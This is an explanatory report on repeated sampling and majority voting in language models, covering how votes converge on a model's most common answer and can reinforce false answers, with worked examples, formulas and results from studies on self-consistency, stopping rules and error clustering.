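# Repeated sampling and hallucination in language models: how aggregating many outputs can reinforce and spread false answers

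## What repeated sampling is, and three ways it can amplify a false answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give different answers to the same question. In repeated sampling, a system sends one prompt to a model many times, with randomness switched on, and reduces the outputs to a single answer, most simply by a vote. The vote filters out mistakes if correct answers tend to match while mistakes differ, but it selects a mistake that most of the outputs share. This report is about mistakes called hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

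Suppose a system asks a model 25 times what year a small town's road bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1931. The town and the counts below are invented.

| Answer | Samples out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 1928 | 13 |
| 1931 (correct) | 7 |
| 1929 | 3 |
| 1934 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 |

A vote returns 1928, with a vote share (the fraction of samples that give a particular answer) of 52%. The right year, 1931, came up seven times, so a user who asked only once would have had a 28% chance of getting it. The vote removes that chance. If the counts for 1928 and 1931 were swapped, the vote would instead remove a 44% risk of getting a false year.

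Real models produce spreads like this one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers from small open models to each question in a trivia set. On some questions, a model gave the same false answer in at least half of the samples, and in some of these cases it occasionally gave the correct answer too, as in the bridge example. On others, the model gave a true and a false answer at similar rates, or gave more than ten different answers. These patterns, along with refusals and occasional errors on questions the model mostly got right, accounted for 96% of one model's errors.

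### How a model draws an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. A setting called the temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

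$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at $T = 2$. Temperature changes the gaps between the candidates but not their order. At $T = 0$ the software always takes the most probable token.

Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, even though they should in principle be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, points this out for models that users reach over the internet. One cause is that computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and a change early in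 the text affects everything after it. *Place Matters* (2025), a comparison of hallucination rates on legal questions, encountered this variation at temperature 0 and handled it by drawing ten samples per question and keeping the most frequent response.

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but it seldom changes which one is most common. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each yes/no question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. The most common answer differed between the two settings in only 2.9% of question-model pairs.

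### Turning many samples into one answer

A majority vote returns the most common answer, even if it appears in less than half of the samples. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) gives an example with five answers to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?": Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. A vote returns Jefferson, the correct answer, with two of the five votes.

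A system has to decide which outputs give the same answer before it can count them. *Place Matters* treated two responses as the same only if they matched word for word. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) extracted the final answer from each solution to a mathematics problem and ignored the working. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped outputs by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

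The system also needs a rule for outputs that contain no answer. Ma and Zhang gave such outputs no vote, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues left out responses that contained neither of the two permitted options. This is sensible in those tests, but it can mislead on open factual questions. If 20 of 25 samples are abstentions, such as "I don't know", and three of the other five give the same false date, a vote that skips abstentions returns that date with an apparent share of 60%.

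Confidence weighting prompts the model to give a confidence score with each answer, then adds up the scores instead of counting votes. If the 13 samples for 1928 each had a confidence of 50 out of 100, and the seven for 1931 each had 95, then 1931, the correct year, would win by 665 to 650. The method depends on true answers having higher confidence scores than false ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the confidence a model states is a poor guide to whether its answer is true.

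Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, so an answer that appeared once can beat one that appeared 13 times. Other systems give the samples to a language model, which picks one or summarizes them all. Some such step is necessary because picking an output at random is no better than asking once, as *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes. The method in that paper asks a judging model whether each output is correct, yes or no. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, models assessed a short answer better when the prompt also listed other answers they had sampled.

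Voting over samples became a standard technique under the name self-consistency. In a paper posted in 2022 and published in 2023, Wang and colleagues had a model reason through a problem several times and kept the most frequent final answer. In 2024, Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. Reviewing this line of work, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that gains grew with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling adds about as much as the one before. They also observe that the successes came in fields like mathematics and programming, where a verifier (any check that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker or a test suite) can select the answer.

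Researchers now group these methods under test-time scaling, the practice of spending more computation when a model answers a question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) calls self-consistency one of the most widely used of them, and new methods often have to beat it to count as progress. In November 2026, Ma and Zhang started from self-consistency, sampling 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models to 150 competition mathematics questions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while coverage, the share of cases where the correct answer appeared at least once among the 16 responses, was 87.7%. In about 9% of cases, then, a model produced the right answer but the vote selected a different one.

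### Why models state falsehoods

Voting can only choose among the answers a model produces, so it matters where the false ones come from. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces them to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It picks up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a person's birthday doesn't follow one. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can still produce a plausible date, which will almost certainly be wrong. This happens even if every sentence in the training text is true.

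Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and sorting given statements into valid and false ones. Any generator doubles as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate of errors in generation and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") the rate of errors in sorting, on a test set that is half valid statements and half false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at the threshold. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must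 therefore generate many false ones.

How many facts a model gets wrong depends on how often facts recur in its training text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear often. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the share of things not yet seen from the share seen only once.

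Language models also give false answers because their training text contains falsehoods and because their design suits some tasks badly. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), has examples of a rare fact and an unsuitable task. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false dates, which leaves a vote without a winner. Counting letters is hard for models because they read tokens rather than letters. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is one, so a vote would choose a wrong number.

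Farquhar and colleagues make much the same distinction between arbitrary errors, which change with the random draw, and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from faulty data or because its reasoning fails systematically. In their example of an arbitrary error, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes answered correctly and sometimes did not, under identical instructions.

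Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for its failure to do so. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a false answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a false answer lost $L$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $L/(1+L)$, or 75% for a penalty of 3. They give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers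 use scores like these to choose between models, so models continue to guess.

A plain majority vote shares this bias. It returns an answer however thin the support, unless abstentions happen to be the most common output.

### Three meanings of "amplify"

The claim that repeated sampling amplifies hallucinations can mean that it produces more false answers, makes false answers look more certain, or spreads them more widely. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

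The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get a false answer, with abstentions not counted as false. On the bridge question, voting made a false year certain, up from a 68% risk with a single sample. An average over many questions can hide losses like this one when accuracy improves on other questions. Bahuguna drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions respectively, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. The averages rose because a minority of questions gained, some of them by more than 60 percentage points.

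The vote share makes an answer seem more certain, so "1928, with 13 votes out of 25" sounds more like a finding than "1928" alone. Readers have some reason to take agreement seriously. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times, the more frequent answers were more often correct. But Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also identified errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples.

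Repeated sampling can make false answers look more certain without making them more common. Suppose a model answers ten questions the same way every time, six correctly and four falsely. Its hallucination rate is 40% whether each question is asked once or asked 25 times and decided by vote. But after the vote, each false answer has 25 votes out of 25, just like each true one, so a reader who takes unanimity as a sign of truth will trust all ten answers.

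Voting can slightly lower the rate of false answers and still return false answers with a large share of the samples. Suppose the leading answer gets 20 of the 25 samples on every question and is false on four of every ten questions. The other five samples are false when the leading answer is true, and true when it is false. A single sample is then false 44% of the time on average, and the vote is false 40% of the time, but each false answer the vote returns has 80% of the samples behind it.

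Wider reach concerns what happens after the answer leaves the system. If 25 people each ask the model the bridge question, they get four different years and one "I don't know", and any two who compare answers may discover that something is wrong. If the system votes first and sends everyone the result, all 25 get 1928 and can't discover the problem by comparing answers. Voted answers can also reach other programs. A developer can train the next model on them, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can store one in its memory or write it into a document that other systems later read. A false answer can spread in these ways even if the hallucination rate doesn't rise and recipients can't see the vote share. When the system passes on only the winning answer, recipients can't tell whether a date won with three of 25 votes or with all of them.

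## Why a vote converges on the model's most common answer

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $q$ each time, and each sample is independent of the others. A vote over three samples is correct if all three are correct, which has probability $q^3$, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability $3q^2(1-q)$. The accuracy of the vote is the sum:

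$$P_3(q) = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If the model is right 90% of the time on a question, voting raises its accuracy to 97.2%, but if it is right only 20% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 10.4%. Voting doesn't change accuracy when the model is right exactly 50% of the time.

More samples push further in the same direction. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact change when an odd number of samples, $n$, grows by two:

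$$P_{n+2}(q) - P_n(q) = \binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,[q(1-q)]^{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,(2q-1)$$

Two extra samples can change the result only if the margin was one vote. Two correct samples turn a one-vote loss into a win, and two false ones turn a one-vote win into a loss. The first change is more likely when $2q-1$ is positive, meaning that the chance $q$ of a correct sample is above one half. Accuracy then rises with every added pair and tends to 1. If $q$ is below one half, accuracy falls with every added pair and tends to 0. If a coin toss breaks ties, adding one sample to an odd number doesn't change accuracy, so four samples are exactly as accurate as three.

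The favorable half of this result comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains that, in suitable circumstances, a group using majority voting outperforms a single member. With repeated sampling, the jury is one model answering many times, and each question has its own $q$. A model with an average accuracy of 62% can be nearly certain to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

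### Easy and hard questions pull in opposite directions

Suppose 60% of a set of yes/no questions are easy for a model ($q = 0.9$) and 40% are hard ($q = 0.2$). The table shows the accuracy of a vote on each group and overall, along with coverage (the chance of at least one correct sample).

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
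| 3 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.625 | 0.795 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.618 | 0.869 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.998 |

Overall accuracy rises by half a percentage point with three samples, then falls below its starting level with five. Going from one sample to three, gains on the easy questions add 4.3 points to overall accuracy and losses on the hard ones subtract 3.8. Going from three to five, the gains add only 1.2 points and the losses subtract 1.8, because the easy questions are already almost always answered correctly while accuracy on the hard ones can still drop.

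The model never abstains here, so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rises only slightly, from 38% with one sample to 40% with 25, but voting makes the false answers look much more certain. A false answer to a hard question gets about 80% of the votes, close to the 90% that a true answer to an easy question gets.

Real models also give false answers with vote shares this large. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in each run. One of the datasets, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases on GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

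Reversals like the one in the table have also appeared in experiments. Liu cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as votes were added, and another in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, became slightly less accurate with more votes. Single-sample accuracy doesn't determine how accuracy will change as votes are added. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a model has a single-sample accuracy of 75%. With more votes, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls quickly on another and rises slowly on a third. On a fourth it dips and then climbs above 75%, and on the fifth it rises and then falls. In theory a curve can change direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls can't add up to more than 50 percentage points.

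### From two answers to many

Most factual questions have more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives the correct date 30% of the time and each of seven false dates 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right, although a single sample is wrong 70% of the time. In the bridge example, the correct year had a similar share, 28%, but lost because the false answers were concentrated on 1928.

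As samples accumulate, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote converges on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, bound the chance that a vote over $n$ samples returns anything else. If there are $k$ possible answers and the two most likely differ in probability by $\delta$, then

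$$\Pr(\text{vote} \ne \text{modal answer}) \le (k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The chance that a vote misses the model's most common answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but slowly when the top two answers are almost equally likely. More samples don't help if the two are exactly tied. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a correct answer has an equally likely rival, each one's chance of winning approaches one half as samples are added.

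The bound holds whether or not the modal answer is correct. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a question therefore tends to 1 if its modal answer is correct and to 0 if it is false. Average accuracy on a benchmark tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the modal ceiling. This ceiling does not apply to coverage, the chance that the correct answer appears at least once in $n$ samples. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ above zero, coverage is $1-(1-p)^n$, which tends to 1. When the modal answer is false, more sampling therefore makes the correct answer more likely to appear but less likely to win the vote.

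All of this assumes that the samples are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities. Separate calls with the same prompt should be nearly independent, but samples that branch from shared reasoning are not. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on winning false answers independent sampling explains. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each false answer, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and compared the results with held-out runs. For five open models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

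For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Those samples came from Ding's data, which 53 students collected using their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have varied from run to run. In a simulation, such variation was more than enough to account for the gap. It is unclear from the data whether the difference comes from the models or from how the samples were collected. Either way, a fixed preference for a false answer is enough to produce a large majority for that answer.

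### How high the ceiling is in practice

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and coverage in logs that other researchers released. The models are older and small by current standards, but the logs contain far more samples per problem than most experiments do. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder competition problems.

| Benchmark and model | Samples per problem | Single sample | Vote | Coverage |
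|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Voting clearly helped in all three cases. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy from 27% to 45%, mostly because the model's wrong answers differed from one another. The correct answer appeared in more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, the model was usually wrong, but the correct answer was still more common than any single wrong one.

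The vote had settled by about 64 samples on MATH-500, when the correct answer had already appeared for most of the problems the vote got wrong. Increasing the number to 256 changed the vote little. With all 256 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) was 43 points higher than the vote's accuracy. Coverage somewhat overstates a model's ability, because one lucky guess counts as much as 200 sound solutions. It is almost meaningless on yes/no questions, since 25 samples will usually include both answers.

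Newer models' answers can vary even less between samples, which gives a vote fewer chances to correct errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five samples per question from several models on the American law school admission test. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of 1,037 practice questions, and when they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. Voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on 18 of the questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but it could not fix most of the remaining errors.

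Bay and Yearick also describe a different ceiling, which concerns how precisely repeated sampling measures a model's score on a benchmark. Samples from the same question tend to be right or wrong together, simply because some questions are easier than others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same question, then $n$ samples of it carry as much information about the benchmark score as

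$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a number that can never exceed $1/\rho$. In the 60/40 example $\rho$ is about 0.5, so the limit is two. Asking 100 of those questions a thousand times each pins down the model's average accuracy no better than asking about 200 questions once, because the main uncertainty is how many easy questions happened to be among the 100. In the GSM8K logs and others like them, $\rho$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, which made 10,000 samples of a problem worth about two.

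A vote over 10,000 samples still has more than two effective voters, because difficulty does not vary once the question is fixed, and further samples keep making the model's most common answer more certain to win. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on MATH-500 and found almost no correlation (about 0.0007) beyond that due to differences in difficulty. The vote stayed at 45% because the most common answer was wrong on the other 55% of problems.

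### Correct answers that lose the vote

If the correct answer is often among the samples, a better rule than counting might find it. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) looked for such a rule using no outside information, only the model that produced the samples. With 24 samples per problem, the small open model Qwen3-4B reached 94.54% on GSM8K by voting. Always choosing correctly between the two most common answers would have raised this to 97.27%, so the correct answer was the second most common on about 36 of the 1,319 problems. Drawing 56 samples instead of 24 did not improve accuracy.

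Most methods the team tried made the results worse or didn't reliably improve them. The team had the model review its own solutions, judge groups of solutions against each other, and reread the problem and start again. They also ranked solutions by patterns in the model's internal activity. Such methods could detect that a group of solutions was stable and coherent, but groups with false answers often were too.

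The method that worked, ARBITER, keeps the vote as its starting point. It asks the model to put into one sentence how each of the two leading answers interprets the problem. The model then solves the problem again, sometimes stating an interpretation first and sometimes starting from one of the two it has already written. ARBITER counts how many new solutions arrive at each answer and computes

$$\Delta = \log\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\log\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\log\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

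where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the original votes for the leader and the runner-up, and the $f$ and $g$ counts come from the two kinds of new solution. The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink when many new solutions land on some third answer. The runner-up replaces the leader only if $\Delta$ is positive.

In one case the leader had 18 votes and the runner-up had 4, which gives a first term of about −1.34. The new solutions favored the runner-up by 13 to 8 and by 4 to 0, which added 0.44 and 1.61, so ARBITER switched to the runner-up.

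Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, ARBITER overrode the vote 168 times. It turned 78 wrong answers into right ones and 35 right answers into wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 55 cases. The net gain was 43 out of 6,267 results, or 0.7 percentage points, and required many extra samples. Cai and colleagues found ARBITER at least as accurate as the vote on all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but most outvoted answers still lost. The new evidence also comes from the same model, so it can repeat the same mistake.

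### Predicting from two calls whether a vote will help

A developer who has a set of questions with known answers can estimate the effect of voting with few model calls. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows what can be inferred from asking each question twice and recording which answers are correct. A vote over three answers is guaranteed to be more accurate than a single answer if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers.

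A third call matters only when the first two split, with one right and one wrong. Choosing one of those two at random gives the right answer half the time, which is no better than asking once. Three votes therefore beat one exactly when the third call is right more than half the time on questions where the first two split.

Two calls can't measure that directly, but they do set a minimum. Let $D$ be the share of split pairs and $W$ the share of pairs with two wrong answers. After a wrong first call, the second call is right with probability

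$$\frac{D/2}{D/2 + W}$$

When a pair of calls splits, one of the answers is right, so the question is more likely to be easy than if we knew only that the first call was wrong. A third call after a split must therefore be right at least as often as a second call after a wrong first one. That second call is right more than half the time exactly when $D > 2W$, which is Liu's condition.

In the 60/40 example, 23.6% of pairs split, and both answers are wrong in 26.2%. More than 52.4% of pairs would have to split to pass the test, so it gives no guarantee. Liu's formulas, using only the pairs, put the accuracy of three votes between 0.575 and 0.693. The true value is 0.625, barely above the 0.620 of a single sample. If every question instead had $q = 0.62$, single-sample accuracy would be the same, but 47.1% of pairs would split and both answers would be wrong in only 14.4%. That set would pass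 the test easily, and three votes would raise its accuracy to 0.677.

Failing the test does not mean that voting reduces accuracy, and passing it does not show how accurate a much larger vote would be. The pair counts in the 60/40 example would also fit a model that is always right on 38.4% of questions, always wrong on 14.4%, and close to a coin toss on the other 47.2%. A very large vote would be right 85.6% of the time if the model's chance of being right on the last group is slightly above one half, but 38.4% of the time if it is slightly below, and two calls can't distinguish these cases.

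Liu tested the method on two yes/no tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In one held-out setting for each task, the pairs of answers implied that a three-answer vote would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. The measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In a third setting, Qwen2.5-7B's pairs of answers disagreed on only about 0.6% of examples. A three-answer vote can't change accuracy by more than half the rate of disagreement, so Liu could rule out a gain of half a point without running the vote.

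The test also applies to questions with many possible answers, because a correct answer with more than half the votes always wins. However, its guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one.

### What a stopping rule certifies

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation when the first ten agree, but stopping as soon as one answer looks convincing is risky because an early lead can be due to chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose the Martingale Majority Certificate, a stopping rule that checks the vote count after every sample and still keeps the risk of error below a chosen limit.

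The rule works like two series of bets. In the first, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new vote will go to the current leader rather than the runner-up. If the leader is not really the more probable of the two, the game is fair or unfavorable, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that the leader is more probable than the runner-up. The second series compares the leader with all the remaining answers combined, in case the model's most probable answer is still among them. Sampling stops when the gambler's total in each series is large enough.

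The guarantee is that the returned answer is the model's modal answer, except with a small probability such as 5%. The web page for *Certified Self-Consistency* gives an approximate number of samples for an error limit $\varepsilon$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up:

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the shares in the bridge example were the model's true probabilities, 52% for 1928 and 28% for 1931, the rule would need about 83 samples at the 5% limit to certify 1928. The certificate would be valid because 1928 is the answer the model gives most often, even though the bridge opened in 1931.

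In the 60/40 example, the rule needs about nine samples to certify a true answer to an easy question and about 17 to certify a false answer to a hard one. At most 5% of the certified answers would differ from the model's most common answer, but about 40% would be false.

The wording of such guarantees can make them sound like guarantees of accuracy. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan state at one point how many samples ensure that the vote is "correct" with high probability, but "correct" here means that it matches the model's most common answer. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) present a later stopping rule for cases where the possible answers aren't known in advance, and they describe its guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness". One use they discuss is emergency-room triage, where a model scores how urgently a patient needs a doctor. The rule would limit the risk of misidentifying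 the model's most common score, but not the risk that this score is wrong for the patient.

The number of samples a certificate needs gives some indication of a problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that harder problems tended to have smaller and more variable margins between the leading answers, so needing many samples is a reason for caution. Needing few samples is weaker evidence that an answer is true, since a false answer can need only 17. Training that makes a model give its most common answer more often, which a later section covers, reduces the number of samples needed whether or not that answer is true.

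Certifying answers to single questions doesn't certify the model as a whole either. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a stricter rule, under which an answer must have more than half of the probability. They chose a candidate answer for each question from a few trial samples, then tested it on new ones. On AIME problems, the candidate had only about 42% of the probability on average, yet the rule certified it on 24% of the problems. Those certificates could be valid for the individual problems, but none of them shows that the model answers AIME problems consistently. For claims about the whole model, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe recommend spreading the samples over many different questions, with just one new sample per question if the total number of samples is the only constraint. A version of the test that treated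 each problem as one piece of evidence did not certify the model on AIME.

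## Why the same false answer recurs across samples and across models

The vote on the bridge question failed because most of the false answers named the same year. Errors cluster like this within one model and across models from different companies, although the measured amount of clustering depends heavily on how researchers count it.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Tan and colleagues define a self-consistent error as a false answer that a model repeats in every sample for a question. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. A separate model compared the answers and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were equivalent and false, and as inconsistent otherwise.

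Requiring all 15 samples to give the same false answer is a strict test. A model that gives that answer with 95% probability on each draw will repeat it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The test therefore classes many errors as inconsistent even though a vote on those questions would almost certainly fail.

Tan and colleagues tested nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models thus made fewer errors overall, but voting could correct a smaller share of them.

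Those models date from 2024, and later results only partly support the trend. In Ding's GPQA data, an answer was "confidently wrong" if at least 80% of the samples agreed on one option and at most 30% were correct. GPT-4.1 mini was confidently wrong in every student's run on 14% of the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 on 28%. The larger model was more consistent here but no more accurate. Ding suggests that later training can have this effect by concentrating a model's probability on one answer, but did not test the explanation.

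Some of this consistency comes from models choosing the same position in the list of options rather than the same content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. A few GPQA questions also seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which makes a model look consistently wrong when it is right.

### How tightly wrong answers cluster

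How much support a correct answer needs to win a vote depends on how tightly the wrong ones cluster. Let $s$ be the share of the wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. The correct answer wins if its share of all samples is above

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

If the most common wrong answer makes up 20% of the wrong samples, the correct answer needs only about 17% of all samples to win. If it makes up 87% of the wrong samples, the correct answer needs about 47% of all samples.

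Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured the share of wrong samples that gave the most common wrong answer on two sets of mathematics problems, with 200 samples for each of 128 problems per set. They looked only at problems where a model's most common answer was wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share was 65–87%, depending on the model. On the harder AIME, it was 20–63%.

These figures overstate how much errors cluster in general, because the analysis includes only problems on which the most common answer was wrong. Errors are most likely to be concentrated on those problems. For some models, the analysis also includes few problems. The lowest share of such problems, 3.9%, is five out of 128.

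Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors they do make match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Switching the reasoning on changes nothing else about the model, so differences in training or size can't explain the result. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer:

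$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give wrong answer $a$. In the bridge example, three false years appear 13, 3 and 1 times among the 17 wrong samples, so $C$ is about 0.60. The table shows the averages for the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has questions from many subjects, here with ten options each.

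| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences could be due to chance on their own, but ten in the same direction are unlikely to be. The pattern also held on problems where both modes made errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

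Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. A vote over reasoning samples therefore fails on fewer problems, but when it does fail, the false answer tends to have more of the votes.

In the table, without reasoning, the larger model's wrong answers matched each other slightly less often than the smaller model's did on all five benchmarks. This fits poorly with the idea that errors become more uniform as models grow, but Althoubi did not set out to test the effect of size, and two models are too few to settle the question. The trend Tan and colleagues found on short factual questions may not extend to mathematics and multiple choice.

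### Errors that survive a change of temperature or wording

In the tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, raising the temperature changed the leading answer in an average of 2.9% of cases across five models, ranging from 0.4% for the most stable model to 6.6% for the least stable. A low rate is unsurprising because these were yes/no questions, where the leading answer changes only if a model's preference crosses 50%. It still means that sampling at a higher temperature rarely corrects the answer when a model favors the wrong one.

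Changing the prompt has a larger effect. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions while varying the order of the options, the order of the worked examples in the prompt, or the wording. They call it prompt multiplicity when different prompts change a model's answers to individual questions but barely change its overall accuracy.

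On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat scored close to 35% whatever the prompt, but its answer to 61% of the questions changed with the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate, but its answer changed on only 31% of the questions, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

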